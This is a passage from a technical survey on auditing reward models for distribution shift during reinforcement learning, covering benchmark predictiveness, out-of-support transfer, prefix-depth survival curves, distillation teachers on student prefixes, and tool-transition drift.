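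*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that asks reward models to pick the one correct response out of four. To see whether benchmark scores predict success in training, Malik and colleagues trained the same policy once with each of 17 reward models. The policy was the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, and they trained it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning method. They also tested best-of-16 sampling, in which the reward model picks the best of 16 samples and the policy's weights stay fixed.

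The table leaves out three deliberately bad reward models. "Skywork" is a second collection of preference pairs. The policy averaged 54.1 on the evaluation tasks before PPO. Best-of-16 used a different set of tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Reward model built from | Preference data | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Tülu 3 model | Tülu, with or without Skywork | 50–69 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
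| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tülu, with or without Skywork | 69–73 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| A Tülu 3 model | Skywork only | 66–67 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 samples, yet they barely improved the policy in PPO. This happened even though Llama 3.1 Instruct and the policy, Tülu 3, started from the same base model and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for reinforcement learning should come from the same lineage as the policy.

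The contrast with best-of-16 is consistent with problems starting once the policy moves. Best-of-16 can make a response at most 16 times as likely as it was under the starting policy, whereas PPO has no such limit. Another explanation is that these reward models gave PPO a weak learning signal. Malik and colleagues cite earlier work in which training also depended on how widely a reward model's scores vary across the policy's responses to a prompt. The final task scores cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

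Support audits can miss differences that come from a reward model's base model. A reward model built from Llama 3.1 Instruct and trained only on the Tülu preference data raised the policy to 56.4, while those built from Tülu 3 on the same data reached 59.5 to 60.7. Measuring distance from the training data would not have distinguished these reward models, because the prompts, responses and labels were the same and only the base model differed. On 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues also found that reward models ranked responses from their own base model, or its close relatives, somewhat higher than other reward models did, regardless of the preference data used. An audit should therefore record the lineage of the reward model and the policy alongside its measurements of the text.

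The Skywork-only results show that the choice of training data also matters, but they do not isolate the effect of the prompts. The Tülu data include responses from the policy that PPO started from, so replacing them changes both the prompts and the responses. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives further evidence that a general benchmark is a poor substitute for testing on the policy's own prompts. Across several language models, a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with the improvement it produced, while its accuracy on prompts from the policy's training set was a substantially better predictor. Matching the domain is still worth doing, but it cannot replace checking the responses.

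### When reward models transfer

A reward model can also be accurate on responses outside its training data. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) trained reward models to prefer responses that agree with a statement over responses that disagree, then tested them on paraphrases of those responses. Ordinary reward models, which add a scoring layer to a language model, ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. Implicit reward models, which score a response by how much DPO has raised its probability, ranked about 2% of the pairs correctly.

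The paper explains the difference by following a single update. If only the scoring layer is trained, an update on a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ changes the score of a new response y′ to a prompt x′ in proportion to

h(x′, y′) · (h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻))

where h is the vector that the network computes for a prompt and response. The new response may share no words with the training data, but its score rises if its vector is closer in direction to that of y⁺ than to that of y⁻. In an implicit reward model, the change also depends on the particular tokens in the responses, and training can lower the score of a good paraphrase. Agreement and disagreement are easy to tell apart, so perfect transfer here promises little for harder judgements. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found a much smaller gap on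 ordinary preference data. Across five settings with shifted data, implicit reward models were on average 3% less accurate than ordinary ones, and at most 7%.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) measured transfer between languages. The reward models were trained on English questions and answers from three Reddit forums, then ranked translated answers to translated questions in Korean, Thai and Chinese. Their average accuracy was 62%, against 66% for reward models trained in the target language. Guessing gives 50%, so about a quarter of the advantage over guessing was lost. Transfer from short argument fragments to long student essays was much worse. The rank correlation with the essays' ratings was 0.51, against 0.86 for a reward model trained on rated essays. Reward models trained on only ten labelled pairs from a safety dataset correctly ranked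 82% to 86% of 7,500 other pairs from the same dataset. Ten pairs can't contain a close match for most of those responses, so a rule requiring one would have rejected many correct scores.

Wu and Choudhury also propose a method that uses unlabelled text from the new domain to make the reward model's internal vectors similar across domains. It raised average accuracy in the language test to 66%, level with training in the target language. Their theory bounds the error on the new domain:

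error on new domain ≤ error on old domain + (K/2) · W₁

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that one distribution has to move to become the other, and K limits how quickly the reward score can change between nearby points. The distance covers prompts and responses together, so matching the prompts alone does not make it small. Unlike a density ratio, it stays finite when the two domains have no responses in common, which allows for good transfer outside the support. A small distance is reassuring only if people would also judge nearby responses alike, and they may not, because two responses can be close by this measure but differ in one decisive fact.

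### Why transfer tests can be too optimistic

Most of these tests use responses that nobody selected for a high score. Reinforcement learning selects for high scores, so it can turn a rare error into a common one. Suppose that a reward model gives 99% of the responses to some prompt the same, correct score and overrates the other 1% by one point. A test on random responses would find the reward model almost always right. But with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the policy that maximises the objective writes an overrated response 99.6% of the time.

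Tests on the policy's own outputs avoid this problem, and some have had good results. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small policy on questions with known answers, using rewards from a language-model judge whose confidence had been calibrated beforehand. The paper checked all 25,600 responses in each run against the known answers. The calibrated judge had a calibration error of 0.074, about half that of an ordinary judge built on the same model, even though the data used to calibrate it contained none of the policy's answers. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, with no sign of over-optimisation. A longer run, a stronger policy or a task without a clear right answer might still have exposed errors.

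When a policy's outputs fall outside the support of the reward model's training data, it is more sensible to collect new judgements on a sample of them than to reject all their scores. The sample would include the policy's highest-scoring responses, and comparing the new judgements with the reward model's scores would show whether they match. Rejecting every score outside the support would discard sound judgements on paraphrases and translations.

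## Measuring drift in prefix length

Length is the easiest property of the policy's outputs to compare with the reward model's training data, because counting tokens requires no further model. Length can refer to two quantities. Response length, L, is the number of tokens in a finished response. Prefix depth, t, is the number of tokens the policy has produced when the reward model gives a score. A whole-response reward model scores each response once, at t = L. A process reward model scores after every step, so a single 3,000-token solution supplies prefixes at many depths.

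Which prefix lengths count as training evidence depends on whether the reward model scores steps or whole responses. If a process reward model is trained on a 3,000-token solution with a label on every step, it has also learned from prefixes of roughly 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens. A whole-response reward model trained on the same solution has only one label, at 3,000 tokens.

### Survival curves and depth ratios

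For a process reward model, a useful summary is the survival curve, a standard tool from medical statistics. Here it gives the share of traces that reach depth t:

S(t) = P(L ≥ t)

Dividing the policy's curve by that of the training data gives a ratio with no standard name, called the depth ratio here:

D(t) = S_π(t) / S_μ(t)

If 2% of the training traces but 40% of the policy's traces are longer than 2,000 tokens, the ratio is 20, meaning a policy trace is 20 times as likely as a training trace to contain a prefix of that length. The table extends the example with invented figures for a set of 50,000 training traces.

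| Depth in tokens | Training traces that reach it | Policy traces that reach it | Depth ratio | Number of training traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40% | 90% | 2.25 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 12% | 70% | 5.8 | 6,000 |
| 2,000 | 2% | 40% | 20 | 1,000 |
| 4,000 | 0.02% | 10% | 500 | 10 |
| 8,000 | none | 1% | at least 167 | 0 |

The counts matter as much as the ratios. A depth of 2,000 tokens is heavily over-represented, but 1,000 training traces reach it, which may be enough to learn from. Only ten reach 4,000 tokens, so sampling error alone could put the ratio anywhere between about 270 and 1,040. None reach 8,000 tokens, where the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.006% for the training share, so the ratio is at least 167.

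The depth ratio counts prefixes per trace, but an auditor may instead want the share of all prefixes that lie at a given depth. If the average trace grows from 600 to 1,800 tokens, the policy produces three times as many prefixes in total, so a depth ratio of 20 at 2,000 tokens means that the share at that depth rises by a factor of 20/3, or about 7.

For reward models that score whole responses, the comparison is between the shares of training and policy responses that end in a given band of lengths. In the table, 1.98% of training responses and 30% of policy responses end between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, a ratio of 15. Comparing bands also detects shortening, which the depth ratio can miss. For the near-empty AgreeSum summaries that Pang and colleagues reported, the depth ratio never rises above 1, although nearly all of the summaries are in a band with no training examples.

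Data on long responses is even scarcer when counted in preference pairs. A pair with one long and one short response mainly trains the reward model on whether the long one is better. To learn which of two long responses is better, the model needs pairs in which both are long. If the lengths in a pair were independent, only 0.04% of pairs, or 10 out of 25,000, would have two responses past 2,000 tokens, compared with 16% of pairs drawn from the policy. In practice the two lengths tend to rise and fall together, so the real number would be higher, and an auditor can count these pairs directly.

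### Scores for unfinished responses

Some methods use a reward model trained on complete responses to score incomplete ones. In reward-guided generation, for example, the language model's weights stay fixed, and the reward model scores the partial response with each candidate token added, which guides the choice of the next token. The reward model also scores incomplete responses during reinforcement learning when a token limit cuts them off.

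Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on full sequences may assign any real number to a partial one. Their example is a reward model that gives every unfinished response a score of 0 and every finished response its correct score. This model can fit the preference data perfectly, but if it guides generation, it leaves the language model's probabilities unchanged at every token except the last.

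The theorem describes what the loss permits, but a trained network may not behave this badly. The same weights score partial and complete text, so a half-finished good answer may well get a sensible score, although no term in the loss requires this. The survival curve of the training data therefore overstates how much evidence a whole-response reward model has about unfinished text. A 3,000-token training response counts toward the curve at a depth of 2,000 tokens, but it gives the model no label at that depth.

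To fix this, Rashid and colleagues also train on prefixes. For every length i, they apply the usual loss to the first i tokens of both responses, labeling the prefix of the preferred response "preferred". This label is noisy because the rejected response may begin better than the preferred one, and they acknowledge that people find it hard to compare incomplete texts. However, they show that with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the difference between two prefix scores gives the probability that a full response starting with the first prefix beats one starting with the second. In their experiments, this method outperformed earlier reward-guided methods.

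### How errors can grow with depth

A longer trace also gives the policy more chances to leave familiar text. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) summarises the classic analysis of behaviour cloning. If a learner makes an error with probability ε on the expert's states, and the cost of each step is bounded, its extra cost over T steps can grow as εT² in the worst case.

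The square comes from adding up the steps. The chance that the learner has left the expert's path by step t is at most εt. Suppose that it never returns and pays a cost of 1 at every step from then on. The expected extra cost is then at most

ε · (1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T + 1)/2

For ε = 1/10,000, this is about 50 for 1,000 steps and 200 for 2,000.

The same reasoning applies to a reward model that is accurate on familiar prefixes and wrong by up to one point on all others. If its step scores are added up, the worst-case error grows with T², as above. If it gives only one score at the end, the expected error is at most εT, or 0.1 for 1,000 tokens and 0.2 for 2,000. Both bounds may be far too high for text, because an odd phrase at token 50 rarely makes the next 2,000 tokens unreadable. Song and Zheng note that the error grows more slowly with T if the learner can consult the expert on the states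 it visits and the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes.

Depth also has an exact relation to the KL divergence. By the chain rule, the divergence between the policy's prefixes and the source's is the sum of the divergences at each token so far:

KL at depth t = Σ_{s ≤ t} E_π[KL(π(· | x, y_{<s}) ‖ μ(· | x, y_{<s}))]

No term is negative, so the sum never falls as t increases. At the 0.02 per token assumed in the earlier maths example, the sum reaches 40 after 2,000 tokens. A long prefix can therefore be unusual even if many training traces are just as long.

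In *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured a closely related ratio for agents that use tools over several turns. They divided the probability that a weaker model assigned to the actions in a strong model's recorded traces by the probability that the strong model assigned to them. The ratio shrank roughly geometrically with each turn, and the turn number accounted for most of its variation. Because the turn number was such a good proxy, they used it in training in place of the noisier ratio.

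A policy also moves away from its own early prefixes quickly. *Teaching a Moving Student* (2026) sampled prefixes from a model at the start of training and found that 99.15% of them had become less likely after 40 updates. Because the prefixes were sampled from the original model, their average log probability must fall with any change in the model's distribution. A decline for most of them is therefore expected, and it does not show that the model's new prefixes are strange.

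### Teachers that grade a student's prefixes

The best recent measurements of how a fixed model performs on another model's prefixes come from on-policy distillation. A student model writes a response, and a usually stronger teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token after each prefix. The student then trains to match these probabilities. Like a process reward model, the teacher has fixed weights but evaluates text from a policy that keeps changing.

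Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More*, tested whether a teacher can still solve a problem after the student has begun the solution. They define the recoverability gap at depth t as

Δ(t) = A(x) − A(x, y_{<t})

where A(x) is the teacher's accuracy from the prompt alone and A(x, y_{<t}) is its accuracy when it has to continue from the student's prefix. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the teacher scored 65.30% from the prompt, 62.70% after 100 student tokens and 51.75% after 300. The student alone scored 50.95%. Within 300 tokens, the teacher had lost nearly all of its advantage, although its own solutions had a median length of about 1,150 tokens.

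Length alone can't explain this loss. If the teacher continued from 300 tokens of its own text, it would be finishing one of its own samples, so its expected accuracy under the same sampling settings would still be 65.30%. The loss therefore depends on who wrote the prefix. The student's text may contain mistakes that are hard to undo, or there may be a support problem, meaning that the text is unlike anything the teacher handles well.

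*O2PD* (Zu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a cross-prefix completion test, in which each of two models continues the other's solutions. On their own, the student solved 73.8% of problems and the teacher 85.8%. The teacher's accuracy fell as the student's prefix grew, while the student's accuracy rose as the teacher's prefix grew. Some decline in the teacher's accuracy is inevitable, because once the prefix is the entire response, the score is simply the student's 73.8%. For the same reason, the student's accuracy must end at the teacher's 85.8%. The informative result is therefore how early the teacher's accuracy falls as the prefix grows.

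In *Meet Students Where They Are*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each teacher the opening part (prefix) of a student's response and averaged the teacher's accuracy over five mathematics competitions. Accuracy fell early for one teacher and more mildly for another. The researchers then trained the teachers by reinforcement learning to reach correct answers from student prefixes, and repeated the test on the same prefixes.

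| Share of the student's response given | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B after training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.99% | 54.39% | 46.63% | 49.14% |
| 25% | 32.76% | 50.46% | 40.32% | 44.80% |
| 50% | 28.91% | 49.88% | 37.08% | 43.36% |
| 75% | 24.82% | 48.56% | 37.73% | 44.34% |
| 90% | 22.36% | 47.68% | 36.51% | 43.83% |

The trained version of Qwen3-4B did worse than the original when starting from the prompt but 21 points better when starting from the halfway mark. Many of the prefixes were therefore recoverable, so mistakes beyond repair don't fully explain the original teacher's failures on them. The prefixes may have been unfamiliar to the original teacher, though the trained version may also have learned to set the student's work aside and start again. Zhang and colleagues point out that they did not test prefixes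 of similar length from other sources, so they can't fully separate the effect of the prefix's author from that of its length.

They also compare the teachers with the students' own accuracy, 12.49% and 29.58%, which they assume is the same at every depth. This assumption is exact when the cut comes at a fixed token, by the argument about finishing one's own sample. It is only approximate when the cut comes at a fixed share of the response, because the position then depends on the response's total length. If wrong solutions run longer, the cut falls later in them, after the student has made its mistake. The true baseline would then be somewhat lower, and the teachers' remaining lead would be larger.

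In *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) separated student responses by whether they ended in a correct answer. Their teacher was the same model as the student, but its prompt included extra information such as a reference solution. As the prefix grew, the teacher's accuracy fell on incorrect responses and stayed level or improved on correct ones. Part of this contrast is again expected, because a long prefix of a correct solution already contains most of the answer. Still, an incorrect prefix could mislead even a teacher that had the solution in its prompt. The contrast suggests that an auditor should never interpret prefix length without also checking the prefix's quality.

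### What the teachers imply for reward models

None of these experiments tested a reward model, so they provide evidence about reward models only by analogy. The teachers had to produce a solution, whereas a reward model only has to judge one. If a prefix contains a fatal error, a teacher that can't recover from the error loses accuracy, but a reward model that gives the prefix a low score is correct. A process reward model could therefore be very accurate at the prefix lengths where a teacher fails.

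*ReasonFlux-PRM* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, although it does not measure accuracy by depth. It tests process reward models trained mostly on tidy final answers by applying them to the long thinking traces that reasoning models write before answering. A 72-billion-parameter reward model gave overlapping scores to thinking traces from DeepSeek-R1 and a Gemini model, but separated the two sources more clearly when it scored only their final answers. This separation is not a measure of accuracy, because no independent judge had ranked the traces.

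Zou and colleagues also used reward models to pick 1,000 training examples from 59,000 and fine-tuned a smaller model on them. The smaller model then scored as follows on MATH-500:

| How the 1,000 examples were chosen | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| At random | 68.4% |
| By Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, from the thinking traces | 67.8% |
| By Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, from the thinking traces | 77.0% |
| By Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, from the final answers | 77.8% |
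| By people | 78.8% |

The smaller reward model did no better than chance on this benchmark, while the larger one lost less than a point when it scored the thinking traces instead of the final answers. Thinking traces also contain more backtracking and revision than final answers, so even the observed losses may have little to do with depth. A direct test would be to label individual steps in the policy's traces and compare the reward model's accuracy at different depths of the same problem.

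Poor supervision at depth also has to be weighed against relevance. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) compares student prefixes with teacher prefixes as the starting points for distillation, with other settings matched. Despite the teachers' trouble with unfamiliar text, student prefixes gave better results, by 1.80 percentage points of average accuracy, and by 3.55 points after training on sequences of 4,096 tokens. Liao and colleagues explain the trade-off with a bound on how far the training loss can be from the ideal one:

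gap ≤ Σ_t [2B · TV(d_t, ρ_t) + E_{ρ_t}(ε_t)]

Here d_t is the distribution of histories that the student reaches at turn t, ρ_t is the distribution used for training, and TV is the total variation distance between them, which runs from 0 to 1. B is the largest possible loss, and ε_t is the error due to an unreliable teacher. Training on the student's own histories makes the first term zero but may raise the second. In the experiments, replaying teacher histories helped on mathematics, where the student was much weaker than the teacher, and made little difference on search tasks. Similarly, discarding reward scores beyond some depth would remove unreliable scores but leave the policy without feedback on the parts of its responses that have changed most.

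### Traces that grow during training

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents how traces changed during reinforcement learning on long tasks with tools. The team trained separate copies of a 375-billion-parameter model for different kinds of work and used no KL penalty.

| Copy trained for | Tokens per trace | Turns per trace |
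|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 10,700 → 18,300 | 13.4 → 19.3 |
| Knowledge work | 27,100 → 35,900 | 20.0 → 14.1 |
| Search | 53,700 → 62,000 | not given |

The knowledge-work copy took fewer turns but wrote more, so its tokens per turn rose from about 1,360 to 2,550. An auditor who counted only turns would conclude that its traces had become shorter. An audit therefore needs separate curves for depth in turns, depth in tokens, and text that the policy did not write. Tool output made up about 84% of a search trace, and the search copy's own writing grew only from 9,100 to 10,100 tokens.

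Programmatic checks and prompted language models supplied the rewards in these runs, so the figures show how far traces can lengthen, not that a reward model lost accuracy. The K2 Team also warns that the figures describe the contents of the training batches and do not establish a change on each task. Training was asynchronous, so each trace joined a batch whenever it finished. Short traces finish first and dominate the early batches, so the average length can rise for a while even if the policy does not change. An auditor can avoid this effect by saving the policy at intervals, running each saved version on the same prompts, and waiting for every trace to finish.

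### Harder prompts, cut-off traces and thin tails

A change in the prompts alone can produce a high depth ratio. Suppose that 1% of responses to easy prompts and 50% of responses to hard prompts pass 2,000 tokens, both in the training data and under the current policy. If 2% of the training prompts are hard, about 2% of the training responses pass that depth. If 80% of the prompts in reinforcement learning are hard, about 40% of the policy's responses do. The ratio is again 20, but it would be 1 in each group if easy and hard prompts were compared separately. The reward model may still be unreliable on hard prompts, but the remedy is to add more of them to its training data rather than limit the length of the policy's responses.

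Token limits distort the curves in the other direction. In the K2 search run, the share of traces cut off at the limit rose from 14.3% to 22.4%, so the average length understates how far the policy would have gone. A single limit does no harm to the survival curve below it, since a trace cut off at 96,000 tokens did reach every smaller depth. With different limits, the simple share is wrong. If half the prompts have a limit of 1,000 tokens and 40% of all responses would naturally pass 2,000, only 20% will appear to do so. The Kaplan-Meier estimator from medical statistics corrects for this:

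S(t) = Π_{u < t} (1 − f_u / n_u)

where n_u is the number of traces that reach depth u and f_u is the number that finish there of their own accord. A trace counts in n_u until its limit cuts it off, and then drops out without counting as finished. The method assumes that the limits are unrelated to how long the traces would have run, which fails if developers give harder tasks a larger budget. Estimating the curve separately for each kind of task reduces the problem.

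Few training traces reach large depths. The relative standard error of a count n is about 1/√n, which is 3% for 1,000 traces, 18% for 30 and 32% for 10, so the depth ratio at large depths can vary widely by chance.

The training responses that reach a long prefix length may also differ from the policy's responses of that length. The longest responses in a preference dataset might be mostly runaway repetitions that the judges rejected, while the policy's long responses are careful derivations. A thousand training responses longer than 2,000 tokens would then teach the reward model little about those derivations, and might teach it to give them low scores.

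## Measuring drift in action patterns

Two traces of the same length can contain very different actions. One agent may read a page after every search, while another runs ten searches in a row without opening a page. An auditor can detect such a change by labeling each step with its type of action, then comparing how often each action occurs in the two sets of traces and which actions follow which. These patterns are much coarser than the text, so a few thousand traces often give usable counts.

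### Choosing a vocabulary and labelling the traces

The auditor first needs a list of possible actions, called the vocabulary. For agents that use tools, the tool names are the obvious choice because the log already records them. Responses without tools need other labels. In a mathematical solution, for example, a person or a language model could label each step as plan, calculate, check, backtrack or conclude. Counting repeated phrases takes less work, with each "wait" or "let me check" counted as an action. The auditor can also track the share of repeated three-token sequences, a measure Pang and colleagues used to identify repetitive translations.

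Malformed and failed tool calls need their own labels. If the auditor drops them, the shares of the other actions change whenever the policy makes fewer mistakes.

The same labeller should process both sets of traces, without knowing which set a trace comes from. Labelling errors can hide a real departure from the support as well as create an apparent one. A single mislabelled training step can make the training traces appear to contain a transition that they do not, and the same transition in the policy's traces will then be wrongly counted as seen. The auditor can reduce this risk by counting a transition as seen only if it occurs in several separate training traces.

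### Comparing transitions

Let Nᵢⱼ be the number of times that action j comes directly after action i. Dividing by the total for action i gives the transition matrix:

Aᵢⱼ = Nᵢⱼ / Σₖ Nᵢₖ

The auditor computes one matrix from the training traces and another from the policy's traces. Each row of a matrix is a probability distribution over the next action.

Rows with few observations are unreliable and contain many zeros. Smoothing adds a small constant λ to every count:

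Aᵢⱼ = (Nᵢⱼ + λ) / (Σₖ Nᵢₖ + Kλ)

where K is the number of actions in the vocabulary. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, use this formula in a model of tool sequences that generates test tasks for agents.

A common way to compare two rows P and Q is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each row is from their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

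With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 bits for identical rows to 1 bit for rows with no actions in common. It stays finite because M is positive wherever P or Q is, whereas the KL divergence of the policy's row from the training row is infinite if the policy takes an action with a training probability of zero. To get a single figure, the auditor can average the row divergences, weighting each row by how often the policy takes that row's starting action.

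The unseen-transition rate is the share of the policy's transitions that never occur in the training traces:

U = Σ_{i,j : Nᵢⱼ(train) = 0} Nᵢⱼ(policy) / Σ_{i,j} Nᵢⱼ(policy)

The training counts here must be the raw ones, because after smoothing every transition has a positive probability.

The table gives an invented example for the action "search". One policy has begun to search repeatedly. The other behaves almost exactly like the training traces, but 2% of the time it runs code straight after a search, which no training trace does.

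| Next action after "search" | Training traces | Policy that searches repeatedly | Policy with a new transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a page | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.784 |
| Search again | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.147 |
| Answer | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.049 |
| Run code | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Divergence from training | – | 0.11 bits | 0.01 bits |
| Unseen-transition rate | – | 0% | 2% |

For the policy that searches repeatedly, the average row M is (0.625, 0.325, 0.05, 0). The two KL divergences from M are 0.118 and 0.097 bits, and their mean is about 0.11.

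The policy that runs code is the only one that makes a transition absent from the recorded data, yet its divergence is only a tenth of that of the policy that searches repeatedly. This is because a new transition with a small rate ε adds only about ε/2 bits. If the policy that searches repeatedly also ran code after 2% of its searches, its divergence would rise from 0.108 to 0.117 bits. An audit therefore needs both the divergence and the rate of new transitions. Even at a rate of 2% per search, about a third of traces with 20 searches each would contain the new transition at least once if the searches were independent.

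### Separating real shifts from chance

An unseen transition is meaningful only if it had enough chances to appear in the training traces. If none of 1,000 independent training searches leads to running code, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on the training rate at about 0.3%, so a policy rate of 2% is a clear departure. With only 50 searches, the limit is about 6%, and the policy may not have changed. Since steps within a trace are related, n should be the number of traces.

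New traces from the original source would also contain some unseen transitions. To estimate how many, the auditor can hold out a tenth of the training traces and compute U for them against the rest. A rate of 1% for the policy is weak evidence of drift if the held-out rate is 0.8%, but strong evidence if it is 0.05%.

The divergence needs a baseline too, since two samples from the same distribution never match exactly. For samples of n₁ and n₂ transitions with k possible next actions, the expected divergence is approximately

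(k − 1)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) / (8 ln 2) bits

With ten possible actions and 100 transitions in each sample, this is 0.03 bits, three times the divergence of the policy that runs code.

Heavy smoothing can also create a false shift when the samples differ in size. Suppose both sets have exactly the training proportions in the table, with 6,000 searches in the training traces and 60 in the policy's, and the vocabulary has 20 actions. With λ = 1, smoothing adds 20 invented counts to each row. These barely affect the training row but make up a quarter of the policy's row, and the divergence is 0.11 bits, the same as for the policy that really searched more. With λ = 0.01, the effect nearly disappears.

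### The same tools in a different order

Counts of single actions can miss a complete change of method. Suppose every training trace follows the first sequence below and every policy trace the second:

- search, open, search, open, answer
- search, search, open, open, answer

Suppose an agent in the training data searches, opens a page, searches again, opens another page and answers, while the policy searches twice, opens two pages and answers. The divergence between their tool frequencies is zero, even though only the training agent can use the first page to improve its second query. The difference appears in the transitions between actions. Half of the policy's transitions (search to search and open to open) never occur in training, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the next-action distributions is 0.31 bits after "search" and 0.50 bits after "open".

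Counting pairs of adjacent actions also misses longer patterns. Keren and colleagues give the example of modifying a reservation after cancelling it, which is a strong sign that a tool sequence is invalid. A transition matrix records this if the two calls are adjacent, but not if the agent runs a search between them. Their model can condition on several preceding tools, which helps but needs far more data. With 20 tools, there are 400 possible pairs and 8,000 possible triples.

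Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *EATS*, used transition matrices to compare two versions of an agent that interprets chest X-rays with six specialised tools. One version had a memory of how well each tool had worked on similar cases. Both used the same underlying model, so the comparison illustrates the method but does not measure drift during training.

The largest change came after calls to a tool that answers questions about an image. With memory, the agent was 44% less likely to call the image classifier next and 243% more likely to call the same tool again. All other transition probabilities changed by less than 0.05. A 243% increase could take a probability from 3% to 10% or from 20% to 69%, so an audit should report the probabilities themselves.

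Li and colleagues also measured each tool's share of calls at each step. The differences were concentrated in the first few calls and were below 5% from the fourth step onwards. Pooling whole traces into one matrix would dilute such a change, so an auditor may want separate matrices for early and late steps.

### Shifts during reinforcement learning

In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) counted an agent's actions before and after reinforcement learning on NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game. The agent, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, could choose primitives (single game commands, such as a step east) or skills (short programs, such as "explore", that can issue many commands). Some of its outputs were invalid and matched neither.

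| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Skills, median share of calls per episode | 41.1% | 77.7% |
| Primitives, median share of calls per episode | 32.9% | 20.2% |
| Primitives, share of all calls pooled | 33.3% | 32.0% |

An auditor who checked only the pooled share of primitives would have found almost no change. Pooling gives long episodes more weight, so a minority of long episodes with many primitives can keep the pooled share high while the typical episode changes. Looping traces could distort a pooled transition matrix in the same way. If 95 traces have ten transitions each and five have 200 each, those five contribute more than half of all transitions.

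Cupiał and colleagues attribute the increase in the share of skills to a fall in invalid outputs, so part of the shift comes from the agent learning to write valid commands. The rest seems to come from the agent growing to rely on a small set of routines for exploring, fighting, opening doors and taking the stairs. The reward was the change in game score, and the comparison is with the untrained model, so the figures show how far action patterns can move during training but not whether they moved outside a reward model's training data.

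*SearchArt* (Huawei Cloud Post-Training Team, 2026) compared tool calls across groups of training traces from a web-search agent and found persistent over-searching. Many traces filled the agent's context window before it could answer, mostly because it repeated searches that found little, not because the search service failed. The team penalized redundant and unproductive tool use instead of discarding every overlong trace, so the agent could still learn from long traces that contained useful work.

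For the earlier supervised stage, the team had removed traces with more than 100 turns, repetitive reasoning or a high rate of failed calls. Such filtering makes sense when the agent is going to imitate the traces. But a reward model trained on the same traces would have had few search loops from which to learn that they deserve a low score. (The actual rewards came from rules, a prompted language model and a formula based on the number of turns.)

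In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on customer-service and similar tasks that involve changing a database, and reported the number of turns, messages and tool calls per trace during reinforcement learning. They warn that these statistics "should not be conflated" with those of their offline data, because curation and synthesis may have given the offline traces different lengths and tool use. A DeepSeek model wrote the offline traces, and the researchers kept only those that left the database in the correct final state. The reinforcement learning traces came from a Qwen model that was still being trained.

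An auditor should therefore count actions in the exact traces the reward model was trained on. Another dataset from the same project may have a different author or filter, even if the tasks and tools are identical.

### How the vocabulary affects the result

The NetHack agent's walk through a dungeon counts as one action if the vocabulary records skills, or as dozens if it records the primitive commands inside them. Cupiał and colleagues also trained an agent that could use only skills. Sorting its actions into just skills and primitives would have shown no drift, because the agent had no primitives to choose. But its mix of individual skills changed, and "explore" became dominant.

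A vocabulary can also be too fine. An airline agent may have one tool that searches for direct flights and another that searches for flights with one stop. If the policy switches from one to the other, every transition to or from the new tool may be absent from the reward model's training data, although the agent is doing much the same thing.

Keren and colleagues had this problem when grouping tool sequences by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another. Giving every edit a weight of 1 put sequences with important differences into the same group. They reduced the weight of replacing a tool to 0.33 if the new tool did a similar job, and to 0.66 if both tools only read data or both changed it. The resulting groups made more sense, but the weights are a matter of judgement. An auditor can repeat the comparison with a coarse and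 a fine vocabulary, and be cautious about a shift that appears in only one of them.

### The same action for a different purpose

A label doesn't record why the agent acted. In one game that Cupiał and colleagues describe, a guard in a vault demanded that GPT-5 drop its gold. None of the available skills could drop gold. The model tried "explore" without effect, opened and cancelled unrelated menus, and walked north and back south. Then it dropped the gold with primitives and walked east along the exit corridor. A vocabulary with a single label for movement would treat the useless steps north and south the same as the steps east that led out.

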